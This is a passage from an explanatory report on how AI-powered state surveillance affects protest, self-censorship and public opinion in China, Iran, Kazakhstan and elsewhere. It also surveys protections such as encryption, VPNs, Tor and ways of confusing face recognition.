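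Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in the counties with surveillance. The shortfall was about 60 per cent larger than the increase in security spending, so the cost of policing can't fully explain it. One would expect this if officials felt less need to keep people content once they could find the troublemakers.

The second-phase result amounts to about 60 additional detentions a year across 660 pilot counties, and the database only includes cases that human rights groups learned about. By 2017, the pilot counties no longer had more political prisoners than the others. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide, but could not tell which. The early phases also used little AI. Xu's findings are best read as evidence about what a government does once it can find its opponents, and AI makes finding them easier.

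### Cameras, algorithms and local officials

More recent work separates the effect of cameras from that of face recognition. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* (2026), a conference paper, used computer vision to find surveillance cameras in 8.2 million street-view images of China, then compared their positions with the locations of 136,330 protests. The number of cameras made no reliable difference to a city's total number of protests. Cameras seemed to prevent protests in the most heavily watched places, but only within about 200 metres, and there were signs that some protests moved a few streets away. Cities with face recognition had clearly fewer protests, especially where cameras were densest.

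The comparison between cities is a correlation, so it can again be biased by which cities buy surveillance. The true reduction is larger than the comparison suggests if police buy face recognition where they expect unrest, and smaller if well-run cities buy more of it. Still, it is reassuring that two studies using very different records of unrest both find little overall effect from cameras alone and a substantial one when software can identify the people filmed.

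The state also monitors its own staff. Chinese cities employ grid workers, who each watch the households in a small area and settle disputes there. The work is tedious and sometimes risky, and their superiors used to have little idea whether they were doing it. The sociologist Han Zhang analysed 51,611 procurement contracts and found that many cities now track grid workers by GPS and make them upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol (Population Studies and Training Center, *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance*, 2026). Protests fell significantly in cities that introduced such systems. The Xinjiang app that scored officials on their tasks served a similar purpose.

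Zhang's finding complicates the others because if a city starts to track its grid workers at about the time it buys face recognition, a researcher who looks only at face recognition may attribute the grid workers' effect to it. The finding also means that protecting citizens from identification would not remove all of the state's ability to prevent protest, because grid workers are neighbours who patrol the area and already know who they are.

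Effects measured in the first few years may also fade. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that monitoring makes people in China more obedient in everyday matters, but that the effect weakens over time as they get used to it and revise their view of the risks. The difference Xu found had also disappeared by 2017.

### China in 2022

Two very different attempts to protest tested the Chinese system in 2022. In the first, bank depositors planned to protest in Henan, and officials reportedly tried to stop them by turning their Covid health codes red. A red code could stop people from travelling, keep them out of public places, or even confine them to their homes. This took no prediction and hardly any AI, because the officials already knew whom they wanted to stop and could confine each person by changing a health code.

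Later that year the system faced a grievance that almost everyone shared. In October banners attacking the country's "dictator" appeared on a bridge in Beijing. In November people in many cities protested against the lockdowns, and some also made political demands. Some held up blank sheets of paper, which expressed dissent without words that a censor could object to. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that a system built to identify individuals struggled to contain a crowd with a common frustration.

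Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) report in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that the protests had grown over months despite censorship and surveillance. On 7 December, with the economy also under strain, the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the Covid rules. Monitoring hadn't kept the protesters at home, but it helped the police find some of them afterwards, including people who had covered their faces.

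Smaller protests have also continued. Carrozza and colleagues cite the China Dissent Monitor, which has recorded a continuing rise in public dissent even as digital control has grown. They attribute the rise to grievances such as unpaid wages, demolished homes and polluted water, which remain after censors delete complaints about them. The rise doesn't prove that monitoring fails because, as they acknowledge, there might have been even more protests without it. Better recording could also account for some of the increase. But the figures rule out the strongest claim for AI monitoring, that it has made protest in China impossible or even rare.

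### Iran in January 2026

In Iran, the state resorted to mass killing. Protests over an economic crisis began on 28 December 2025, spread to all 31 provinces and soon became a demand for fundamental change. Millions of people joined. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that even before the uprising, many women were openly defying the rules on covering their hair, despite the government's AI street cameras.

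On the evening of 8 January, Iran's government cut off internet, mobile and landline services. This stopped people from coordinating and hid what followed, but it must also have deprived the state of much of the data that digital monitoring depends on. The next day, the National Security Council reportedly ordered security forces to crack down "without any restraint", according to the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026). Witnesses saw them fire on crowds with rifles, shotguns and heavy machine guns. In September 2026, the mission concluded that the crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, as The National reported in *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026).

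Nobody knows how many people died. On 21 January the government put the total at 3,117, including members of the security forces. A day later, Iran Human Rights rejected this figure in *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026). The group had already documented at least 3,428 killings and thought the real number was much higher. The British government's *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026* reports that a human rights news agency had confirmed 6,221 deaths by 28 January and was investigating 17,091 more, which would bring the total to 23,312 if all were confirmed. By March the UN mission was citing a rights organisation's estimate of more than 7,000 deaths, over 230 of them children.

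The highest figures rest on less direct evidence. The British bulletin gives estimates of about 12,000 to 20,000 deaths for mid-January. Reports from doctors suggested at least 20,000, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Iran protest deaths seen rising with one estimate topping 20,000*, and Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the toll may have passed 30,000. It is reasonable to treat 7,000 as a minimum and any more exact number as uncertain, especially since Iran has refused to admit the UN's investigators.

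The authorities then pursued the survivors. One rights organisation estimated that they had arrested more than 50,000 people by mid-February, and the judiciary said it had issued over 8,800 indictments. These totals don't separate people identified by cameras from those seized in the street or named by other detainees, so they are weak evidence for the power of AI. Iran is also a poor test of what China's system could do, because Iran's best-known cameras had a much narrower purpose. The case does show that a government with AI monitoring may still face an uprising, and may still survive it by shooting people.

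### Why monitoring can deter protest and still fail

The measured effects can be reconciled with the mass protests because, even if the central estimate in *AI-tocracy* is correct, a prefecture with much more police AI still had three-quarters of the unrest that favourable weather would otherwise have produced.

The method also picks out protests that bad weather can prevent. People whom a thunderstorm keeps at home were probably undecided about going, and a greater risk of being identified may keep them at home too. People who protested in November 2022, after nearly three years of Covid controls, or who faced gunfire in Tehran, were not basing their decision on the weather. Beraja and colleagues also controlled for anything that affected the whole country in the same quarter, which makes their estimate more trustworthy but leaves it with little information about a wave of national anger.

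Each protester's risk also depends on the size of the crowd. Suppose the police in a city can trace and punish 500 people after a protest. In a crowd of 200, they can punish everyone. In a crowd of 50,000, the risk is one in a hundred. If AI lets the police deal with 5,000 people, the risk in the large crowd rises to one in ten, and a crowd of 2,000, once fairly safe, no longer is. AI monitoring therefore raises the number of people who have to turn out before each of them is reasonably safe. A large enough crowd can still provide that safety, because police have to question and detain people. If two million Iranians protested, the 50,000 arrests would amount to one person in 40, though by then many people probably feared being shot more than being arrested.

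Stored footage weakens safety in numbers, because the police can work through it for months after a protest. People who expect this may stay away from even a large crowd. Nobody has yet measured how strong this fear is, and the Chinese protests of 2022 show only that it wasn't strong enough to prevent them.

The other part of the explanation is that some protests depend on organisers more than others. In Xu's account, radicals bring moderates together, so the police can stop a protest by removing those few people in advance. This works against a strike planned by a dozen workers, and it worked against the Henan depositors because officials had their names. But when the whole country is under the same lockdown, or the currency collapses, people can turn out with hardly any organisation, so there are fewer organisers whose arrest would prevent the protest.

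Monitoring could make the rare large protests more likely. If local officials prevent small protests, they and their superiors may hear less about what is making people angry. Xu's results suggest that local officials also spend less on keeping people content. The monitoring can itself become a grievance. In survey experiments with more than 2,000 people in China, respondents supported digital surveillance less once they knew the state meant it for control (Chen and Zhan, *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, 2025). Anger could plausibly build up unnoticed this way, but no study has shown that this caused the protests of 2022 or 2026.

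How often monitoring fails can't be estimated from China in 2022 and Iran in 2026, since those cases drew attention because mass protests happened. When police prevent an uprising by arresting a few people early, there is no protest to study. A better test would compare Chinese cities that had equally strict lockdowns in November 2022 but different amounts of police AI. If protests were just as large in the cities with the most face recognition, that would be strong evidence that it stops deterring people when enough of them are angry. If protests were smaller there, that would be a stronger argument than existing studies provide for putting protective measures in place before the next such moment.

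## Measuring the effect on privacy and speech

A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from lawful speech or action because they think someone may be watching. Researchers can study protests by counting traces such as news reports, photographs and arrests, but someone who deletes a joke before posting it, or decides not to ring a friend who is in trouble with the police, leaves no such traces.

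*The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) quotes the legal scholar Daniel Solove on why surveillance's effect on speech is so hard to measure. Nobody can know for certain what people would have said without it. If a court takes people's word that surveillance kept them quiet, anyone can claim a chilling effect, but if it demands proof, there will often be none to give.

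A chilling effect and a loss of privacy can occur separately. Police who secretly read a woman's messages invade her privacy even if she never finds out. An unplugged camera invades nobody's privacy, but it can still make people watch what they say. Most research on chilling effects measures how people react when they learn or remember that someone may be watching, so it can't show how much a state collects.

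| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic data | What large numbers of people stopped reading | The reason has to be inferred |
| Surveys | How many people say they approve or keep quiet | Frightened people may not answer honestly |
| Experiments | Whether a reminder of surveillance causes a change | The reminder is brief and artificial |
| Interviews | How fear affects friendships and organisations | Few people, and nobody to compare them with |
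| Historical records | Effects that last for decades | The surveillance was of an older kind |

### A model of who keeps quiet

Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, work out when silence is a person's best choice. Their model has one authority, such as a government, and many individuals who each decide how openly to dissent. It uses six quantities:

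- δ is how much a person wants to dissent, from 0 to 1.
- a is how much dissent she expresses, which can be anything from 0 to δ.
- β is her boldness, meaning how much she cares about acting as she wishes compared with avoiding punishment.
- τ is the authority's tolerance, the amount of dissent it lets pass.
- ψ is the severity of the punishment.
- ν is the level of surveillance, from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the authority sees everything.

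The authority notices an act with probability ν + (1 − ν)a. Even without surveillance, it will probably notice very open dissent but usually miss quiet grumbling. In the simpler version of the model, everyone it catches going beyond τ gets the same punishment, ψ.

Someone whose δ is no higher than τ can say everything she wants, which Daymude and colleagues call compliance. Anyone else does best either to cut back to τ and stay safe (self-censorship) or to express everything and risk punishment (defiance). She defies if

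β(δ − τ) > ψ[ν + (1 − ν)δ].

The left side is what she gains by speaking freely instead of holding back, and the right side is the punishment she can expect on average.

Suppose β is 2, τ is 0.2 and ψ is 1. The table shows what three equally bold people do when surveillance rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

| Desired dissent | Gain from speaking freely | Expected punishment at ν = 0.2 | Expected punishment at ν = 0.8 | What the person does |
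|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None needed | 0 | 0 | Complies both times |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.92 | Defies at first, then cuts back to 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.92 | 0.98 | Defies both times |

Better surveillance silences people with a moderate desire to dissent. It raises the level of desired dissent above which people defy the authority from 0.5 to 0.67, and even perfect surveillance would raise it only to 0.7. The most outspoken people continue to dissent because the authority would probably have noticed them even without better surveillance. The authority would have to raise the severity of punishment to 1.6 to silence them too. A researcher who followed only a country's best-known critics could therefore conclude that new surveillance had no effect, when it had silenced many less committed people.

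The pattern changes if the punishment grows with the offence. With a severity of 3 and weak surveillance, people who want to dissent slightly more than the authority allows (up to about 0.39) do so, because they are unlikely to be noticed and would be punished lightly. The person at 0.6 now cuts back to 0.39 instead of going silent. When surveillance rises to 0.8, everyone above the limit cuts back to 0.2, so even mild dissent above the limit disappears.

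Daymude and colleagues also simulated an authority that learns by trial and error. In each round, it made a small random change to its tolerance, surveillance or severity, and kept the change if it reduced the combined burden of dissent and of punishing people. In one run with 100,000 people, the authority first became more tolerant, because punishing almost everyone would have been too great a burden. It then gradually lowered its tolerance while increasing surveillance and severity, and by round 5,000 it had silenced nearly all dissent. When people were bold enough on average, the authority almost never arrived at such a policy, which is a reason to think that early resistance matters.

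These results depend on the generous assumptions that surveillance costs the authority nothing and requires no police officers to follow up what it detects. The model also assumes that people decide alone, so dissenting in a group is no safer, and that their boldness never changes. Daymude and colleagues compare the model with real events, including China's Hundred Flowers Campaign of 1956–57, when Mao invited criticism and then punished the critics. They don't fit it to data, so it offers an account of how self-censorship could work but no estimate of how common it is.

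### What people stopped reading

In June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) investigated whether people then avoided reading about terrorism. Penney took 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism keywords used by the US Department of Homeland Security, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014.

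Average monthly views fell 19 per cent, from 2.78 million before the revelations to 2.25 million afterwards. These averages don't show whether views fell suddenly or were already declining, so Penney fitted separate trends to the months before and after June 2013, allowing for Wikipedia's total traffic. The trends showed an immediate fall of almost 30 per cent.

The article on Hamas distorted that figure. It normally had about 72,000 views a month, but 929,000 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were at war in Gaza. Without it, views immediately fell by just under 20 per cent. The long-term trend also reversed, from a gain of about 30,000 views each month to a loss of 33,000.

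Penney then compared the 31 articles that online volunteers had rated most sensitive with 25 articles about security agencies and related bodies, which should attract similar readers but worry them less. Views of the sensitive articles dropped by more than a quarter, while views of the others hardly changed.

This is good evidence that something specific to terrorism articles happened in June 2013, and fear of surveillance is the most natural explanation. But the Boston Marathon bombing that April may have drawn extra readers to them, which would make the later fall look bigger. The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker than for a sudden one, because the trend reversed only when Penney left out the Hamas article.

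The readers were mostly in the English-speaking world, where reading an encyclopedia carries almost no legal risk. If even they were put off, people in an authoritarian state have much more reason to be. But a similar leak there might not cause a larger fall in reading, because people may already have stopped reading about the riskiest subjects.

Festic, Buchi and colleagues followed a representative sample of people over time in an experiment. Exposure to data monitoring made a given person less comfortable sharing opinions and looking up information online, but people with more exposure overall weren't reliably less comfortable than those with less. Researchers who compare heavily and lightly monitored people at a single moment could therefore miss a chilling effect that appears when they follow individuals.

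### What a reminder of surveillance does

Kazakhstan is a closer comparison for authoritarian monitoring. Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, surveyed 5,025 people there in November 2023. Respondents were randomly shown a reminder that the government might access information about their online activity, an assurance that encryption protected their answers, or neither. They then answered three sensitive questions and a harmless one about working long hours. The sensitive questions asked whether it is justified to protest for political change, to help Russia avoid sanctions, and to invade Ukraine (half the questionnaires called the invasion Russia's "Special Military Operation").

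Without a reminder, 29 to 32 per cent of respondents chose "prefer not to answer" on each sensitive question. The reminder raised this share by an average of 3.3 percentage points and had no effect on the harmless question. Most of the effect came from the question about protest, and the effect on the sanctions question could have been due to chance.

The reminder raised refusals by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and by 0.9 points among everyone else, perhaps because the first group knew better which subjects were dangerous. But people who didn't follow foreign media refused more often to begin with, so the reminder may have had less room to change their behaviour.

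The 3.3-point figure measures how much more people hid after reading one short text, in a country where they already had reason to be careful. It leaves out what they would have hidden without that reminder, so it is not the total effect of surveillance in Kazakhstan.

The assurance of privacy made no measurable difference. Karpa suggests that people react more to losing privacy than to gaining it, but the conclusion that privacy technology can't make up for growing surveillance goes too far. In 2019 Kazakhstan's government made people install a certificate that could decrypt their internet traffic, so they had good reason to doubt a stranger's promise about encryption. Using an app for years without trouble might persuade them more than reading one paragraph. Still, the result should warn anyone designing protections that people may stay silent if they don't trust the encryption, even when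 it works.

*The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (Xu, 2023) compared digital surveillance with human informers. More than 500 students at two Chinese universities read about a campus issue in which the authorities used digital surveillance, in-person surveillance or neither. Both kinds of surveillance made students less willing to speak out and to protest. They also made students expect fewer others to join in, which seems to have been the main reason for their reluctance.

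In-person surveillance clearly reduced students' trust in other people and their belief that the government was legitimate. Digital surveillance reduced trust only slightly, and its effect on belief in the government's legitimacy could have been due to chance. Xu's explanation is that people have evolved to notice when other humans are watching them, and digital surveillance doesn't give them that cue. It also doesn't rely on informers, who may betray friends or invent stories to settle quarrels. If Xu is right, digital surveillance can silence people about as well as informers can while provoking much less resistance.

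Students may not act as they say they would in an imagined case, so Xu also used a national survey of nearly 11,000 people that was under way when explosions killed 173 people in the port of Tianjin in August 2015. Online surveillance and censorship increased tenfold immediately afterwards. People surveyed just after the explosions felt less free to speak or to petition the government than those surveyed just before, but they did not trust each other less. A deadly accident could affect these answers in ways unrelated to surveillance or censorship, although people also felt less secure about speaking in provinces where the police had more surveillance capacity.

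Carrozza and colleagues suspect that digital control wears down trust in institutions, as people keep running into censorship and realise that the state is watching. Xu's experiment can't rule this out, because it measured an immediate reaction and a loss of trust might take years. But Carrozza and colleagues haven't measured this loss directly either, so Xu's evidence is stronger for now.

### What activists describe

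Experiments miss much of how surveillance affects the people a state most wants to watch. Murray and colleagues interviewed 32 people in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe, all of whom had experienced government surveillance or strongly suspected it. They included opposition politicians, journalists and human rights defenders.

The interviewees overwhelmingly described three effects. They censored themselves. They avoided people and organisations they thought the state was watching, and others avoided them for the same reason. They also trusted each other less, which made it harder to organise. The accounts from the two countries were very similar, even though the countries differ in society and politics.

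Avoidance of people under surveillance is especially important because it spreads the damage to people who aren't being watched. If a state watches one organiser and ten of her acquaintances stop answering her calls, the state has cut ten connections without watching any of those acquaintances. Surveys of the general public are unlikely to detect this, since most people don't know any organisers.

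People under surveillance also usually have options between speaking freely and staying silent. *'I started seeing shadows everywhere'* (Stevens, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) documents varied chilling effects in Zimbabwe. A person may continue her political work but change whom she meets or how she phrases things. Crowds can change in similar ways. According to *When Visibility Becomes a Liability*, a 2026 report from the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, protesters in Turkey, Serbia and Georgia hide their identities and take more care with their phones. Younger people increasingly keep the protests going while those with more to lose stay away. Counting protests would miss these changes if the number of protests stayed the same.

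Murray and colleagues deliberately chose people with reason to be afraid, so the interviews can't show how common these effects are in the population. They also can't isolate the effects of AI, because the surveillance combined digital tools with agents who followed people in person. The interviews are most useful for showing what a larger study should try to measure.

### Two archives from before AI

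The longest records come from communist states that relied on informers. In East Germany, about 1 per cent of the population secretly informed for the Stasi in the 1980s. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) asked whether places with more informers were still worse off after German reunification in 1990.

Like the Chinese police, the Stasi may have watched troubled places more closely. But each Stasi district office decided how intensively to spy, while almost every other policy came from the central government in East Berlin. Lichter and colleagues could therefore compare neighbouring counties on either side of a district border, which had nearly the same policies but often different numbers of informers.

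One standard deviation more spying, equal to just over a third of the average density of informers, lowered people's trust in strangers by an estimated 0.1 standard deviations and made them less interested in politics and less likely to intend to vote. It also cut individual income by 84 euros a month, increased the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points and made self-employment less common. The loss of trust came before the economic losses, and people in heavily watched places also got less education, which seems to explain much of the economic damage.

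The border comparison is a strong design, and these costs outlasted the state that caused them. But cameras may not impose the same costs. East Germans learned that their colleagues and friends might be informers, which is the feature Xu found so damaging. The Stasi results apply best where AI monitoring still depends on people, as it does with China's grid workers and the officials who visited homes in Xinjiang.

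In Communist Poland, secret-police surveillance seems to have led to more protest. Researchers matched records of secret police officers in Upper Silesia, a region of 297 municipalities, with 276 strikes by the Solidarity movement between 1980 and 1986. Each additional officer in a municipality was associated with 0.09 standard deviations more protest. The figure was 0.16 when they compared each municipality with itself in other years and adjusted for national trends.

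Here too, the police may have sent more officers to rebellious towns, so the researchers looked at where priests were vulnerable to recruitment. In the 1950s, the secret police had turned some Catholic priests into spies, who helped recruit others. The Church opposed the government and assigned priests itself, mostly to fill vacancies, so whether a town had a priest the police could blackmail or persuade was largely chance. Towns with such a priest ended up with more surveillance and more protest.

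Former dissidents said surveillance led people to protest for two reasons. Being spied on made them angry, and it also made everyone suspect everyone else, so joining a protest was a good way to prove that you weren't an informer. One man went on a public hunger strike to clear himself of suspicion.

Anger would change the result of Daymude and colleagues' model, which keeps boldness fixed. In the example above, strong surveillance silenced the person whose desired dissent was 0.6. If the surveillance also angered her enough to raise her boldness from 2 to 2.5, she would gain 1.0 from speaking freely, more than the expected punishment of 0.92, and she would defy the authority again.

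Poland is only one case, and it had two things that most closely monitored populations lack: a powerful independent Church and, from 1980, a trade union that millions of people could join. AI monitoring may also provoke less anger than human informers do, because people don't have to prove to one another that they aren't part of it. The Polish evidence shows that surveillance can backfire, but it isn't a good reason to expect AI monitoring to do so.

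### Public support and hidden opinions

Many people, including in authoritarian states, say they approve of surveillance. In *Facial Recognition* (2020), a survey in four countries, 52 per cent of Chinese respondents supported government surveillance and 16 per cent opposed it. British respondents also favoured it, by 44 to 24 per cent, while opponents slightly outnumbered supporters in Germany and the United States. These results challenge the view that governments impose AI monitoring on unwilling people. Citizens may value protection from crime, or trust their government more than outsiders do.

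Survey answers about surveillance depend heavily on how the question is worded. Karpa reports that only 31.6 per cent of people in Kazakhstan think the government should have the right to monitor all emails and other online information, compared with 60.6 per cent in China. Yet when Karpa and Rochlitz extended their research in *Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions* (2024) to Kazakhstan in March 2025, they found that 78.1 per cent approved of "algorithmic governance", a phrase that suggests faster public services rather than the monitoring of private messages.

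Support also depends on what people know. In their earlier experiments in Russia, Turkey, Germany, the United States and Estonia, Karpa and Rochlitz found that people in both democracies and autocracies supported digital government systems less once they knew the government might misuse them. In the four-country survey, only 13 per cent of Chinese respondents thought their government had used domestic surveillance negatively in the past, compared with 41 to 54 per cent elsewhere. Some of the Chinese support may therefore be sincere but based on information that the state controls.

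Majority support also means little to the people most likely to be targets. Karpa's *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening* describes the American part of the five-country study, in which some respondents learned that a face recognition system could identify people at unauthorised protests. About 41 per cent approved, the lowest of the five countries. Approval was 33 per cent among people under 30, who are more likely to protest, and 51 per cent among those over 60.

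Some respondents may not be telling the truth. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for misrepresenting what you want under social or political pressure. Questions about surveillance are especially vulnerable to preference falsification, because people who fear surveillance have the most reason to tell a stranger that they like it.

In the Chinese survey, support for surveillance exceeded opposition by 36 points. Opponents posing as supporters could account for that whole gap if they made up roughly 18 per cent of respondents, or about one in three of those who claimed to support surveillance. That is a large share, but not impossible in a country where, as Karpa notes, other researchers have found high rates of self-censorship.

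Refusing to answer can also distort a survey. In Karpa's experiment, 36.7 per cent of those who answered the question about Ukraine without a reminder of surveillance said that the invasion was justified, compared with 39.9 per cent of those who answered after reading one. Hardly anyone needed to change their answer to produce this difference, because most of those whom the reminder deterred from answering would otherwise have called the invasion unjustified. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it illustrates how fear could make a government's policies look more popular than they are.

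Even honest approval of surveillance doesn't rule out a chilling effect. Someone can be glad that cameras deter burglars and still avoid discussing politics on camera. Karpa also suggests that people may approve of surveillance partly to cope with the stress of living under it.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem with a list experiment. Half the respondents see three harmless statements, and the other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I worry that the government reads my messages". Each person reports only how many statements she agrees with. If the averages are 1.5 and 1.9, about 40 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement, although nobody has revealed her own opinion. If only 15 per cent admit to the worry when asked directly, roughly 25 per cent of the population is hiding it.

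## Choosing protections against AI monitoring

No single tool protects against every stage of AI monitoring, so the right choice depends on which stage threatens the people in question. The table matches protections to stages. It also includes blocking, a separate tactic that governments use to push people off private channels and onto ones officials can read.

| What the state does | Protection | Who has to cooperate | How it fails |
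|---|---|---|---|
| Collects messages and contacts | End-to-end encryption, tools that hide metadata | The app's developer and everyone in the conversation | Police get into the phone itself |
| Blocks private channels | VPNs, Tor, satellite links | A provider outside the state's control | The state cuts the connection or punishes users |
| Identifies faces | Masks, altered images | Nobody | Police use another clue, or better software later |
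| Links records | Data minimisation, differential privacy | Whoever holds the data | The holder refuses, or the law forbids it |
| Flags people | Explanation and audit | Usually the system's owner, and always somebody who can overrule it | Nobody with power acts on the findings |

Protections against linking and flagging depend heavily on the institutions that do the monitoring, so they suit countries with working courts. People in an authoritarian country can adopt encryption, VPNs and masks without asking permission, which is why governments put so much effort into attacking these tools.

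### Hiding messages and contacts

With end-to-end encryption, each phone creates two related keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Two phones can combine these keys into a shared secret that the company carrying their messages never sees, so its servers handle only scrambled text.

Governments can still read encrypted messages by getting into the phones themselves. *Tunnel Vision* (Baker, Berglund and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of at least 74 governments that turned to commercial firms for spyware or phone-searching tools between 2011 and 2023. But police have to infect or seize each phone separately, so encryption still forces a government to choose its targets, which is a large gain over a system that reads everyone's messages.

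Encryption also leaves metadata exposed, the record of who contacted whom, when and from where. This can be more dangerous for an organiser than the content of the messages, because police can use it to trace other members of a group from one they already know. Tor, a free network run by volunteers, hides the connection between a person and the site she visits by passing her traffic through several relays, none of which receives the whole route. Someone who can watch both ends of the connection may still match them by timing. Padding the traffic with dummy data makes this harder but uses bandwidth, which is scarce on a cheap mobile plan.

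Somebody could also break the mathematics behind encryption, which is the reason for the move to quantum-resistant methods, but governments have usually found it easier to get around encryption than to break it. Baker and colleagues counted at least 17 of 72 countries where governments blocked end-to-end encrypted services in the five years to March 2025.

### Getting past blocks and shutdowns

A virtual private network, or VPN, encrypts a person's traffic and sends it through a server in another country. Anyone monitoring the local network sees only a connection to that server. In response, censors block the addresses of known VPN servers or use deep packet inspection, which recognises the pattern of a VPN's traffic without reading the contents. The most advanced systems also probe suspicious servers to check whether they run circumvention tools.

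Developers have responded by disguising traffic. Tor uses unpublished relays, some of them running in volunteers' browsers, and in 2024 it launched a tunnel that makes connections look like ordinary web traffic. Another method, domain fronting, hides a request to a forbidden service behind a permitted address on a large cloud platform. Baker and colleagues argue that such methods make censorship more damaging for a government, because blocking the disguised traffic also blocks traffic that its own businesses need.

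Governments in at least 21 of the 72 countries blocked anti-censorship tools in the same five years, and many also punished users. A tool that gets through the firewall can therefore still be dangerous to have on a phone. In Myanmar, security forces stopped people in the street, searched their phones and fined those who had a VPN. Tanzania set a minimum of two years in prison, or a fine, for people who don't tell the regulator about their VPN use. A Chinese court sentenced Mehmut Memtimin, a Uyghur student, to 13 years in prison for using a VPN to reach "illegal information".

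Choosing a VPN also means deciding which provider to trust, because the provider can see which sites its users visit. Iran banned unapproved VPNs in February 2024, and domestic VPN companies have flourished since. A former Iranian cybersecurity official said the authorities have access to extensive data from these companies, so installing one of their VPNs to escape monitoring may make monitoring easier.

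Disguises stop working once a government blocks everything except an approved list. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) describes how, in September 2025, Russia introduced a register of services that internet providers should keep running during shutdowns. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, the Iranian government kept most people off the internet for about 88 days, the longest national shutdown in the 16 years of the Freedom on the Net survey. By May, telecoms companies were selling "Internet Pro" packages at five times the usual price to customers who consented to surveillance. Disguises rely on governments being reluctant to harm the economy by blocking too much, and these packages weaken that reluctance because the people whose complaints the government might heed can buy their way back online. Approved lists don't always work as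 intended, though. During Russia's shutdowns in May 2026, people reported that even registered sites were unreachable.

Shutdowns are becoming more common. Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025* counts 313 in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. The Internet Society's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* uses a different method and finds only 916 in seven years, of which 70.8 per cent lasted a day or less. People can therefore wait out most shutdowns, but even a one-day shutdown can hide election fraud or a massacre.

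A VPN doesn't work without an internet connection. A satellite terminal such as Starlink's bypasses the national network, but somebody has to pay for it, smuggle it in and hide it. Iran jammed Starlink's signals, and Vesteinsson reports at least one case in which a man accused of having a terminal died because officers arrested him so violently. Satellite links look more useful for getting evidence out through a few people who accept the danger than for keeping a whole population online.

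Blocking technology also spreads. According to CEPA's *Authoritarians Are Ramping Up Online Censorship*, a Chinese firm that exported censorship equipment to Pakistan has reportedly sought customers in Ethiopia, Kazakhstan and Myanmar. Governments can now acquire some of China's censorship abilities without having its engineers, and developers of circumvention tools may soon face similar equipment in many countries.

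### Russia's compulsory messenger

Russia is replacing private messengers with Max, an app whose operator, the Russian technology company VK, can read users' messages. Russia blocked Signal in August 2024 and WhatsApp in February 2026, and it has blocked Telegram on a large scale since March 2026. Since September 2025, the law has required sellers to pre-install Max on every smartphone and tablet. People increasingly need Max for government services, including enrolling a child in school.

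The digital security group InterSecLab tested the messaging app Max between March and May 2026 by capturing its traffic inside the phone, just before the app encrypted it. InterSecLab's *The Max Messenger* (2026) reports that Max has no end-to-end encryption, so VK's servers can read every message. The app uploads the user's whole address book, including names and numbers. VK also transcribes voice messages on its servers, which makes them searchable. InterSecLab found no evidence that VK or the state had used any of these abilities against a particular person.

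Max also checks whether the phone is running a VPN. When the testers tried to reply to a message with one switched on, the app filled the screen with an instruction to disable it and gave them no way to bypass it. An ordinary user then has to choose between using the VPN to read independent news and using Max to contact the school. The check doesn't detect a VPN running on a home router, and people can also avoid it by keeping Max on a separate phone. The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026) describes an interior designer in Moscow who turns on a VPN to message friends abroad on WhatsApp, turns it off to buy a train ticket, and picks up a second phone to read messages from clients.

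Most people won't go to this trouble, and the state is making the approved app cheaper as well as harder to avoid. Major mobile carriers agreed in July 2026 not to charge for data used by Max, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data Fees for State-Backed Max Messenger* (2026). A regional official told the newspaper Vechernyaya Kazan that 89 million Russians had registered by September. He conceded that this resulted from restrictions on other apps, but said so many people wouldn't use Max if it were really inconvenient.

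Russia's experience suggests that even when protection has a head start, a state may be able to take it away fairly easily. Millions of Russians were using WhatsApp before the government blocked it. The government didn't have to break WhatsApp's encryption, because messages sent through Max don't have that protection. The head start still helps, since people like the designer have friends on WhatsApp and a reason to keep a VPN, but protection that used to be automatic now takes daily effort.

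### Confusing face recognition

Face-recognition software turns a face into a list of numbers and looks for stored photographs with similar numbers. A person can defeat it by covering the features it needs. She can also use what researchers call an adversarial perturbation, altering an image or wearing a pattern so that the numbers change while the face still looks normal to other people.

Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, argue that such attacks on AI can serve civil liberties, and that defences against them can help suppress dissent. By this argument, the attack can be the protective measure, since an engineer who makes face recognition harder to fool fixes a security flaw but also removes a way for protesters to avoid being identified. They also discuss membership inference, an attack that tests whether somebody's data helped to train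 a model, which could show a citizen that the police had used her photograph.

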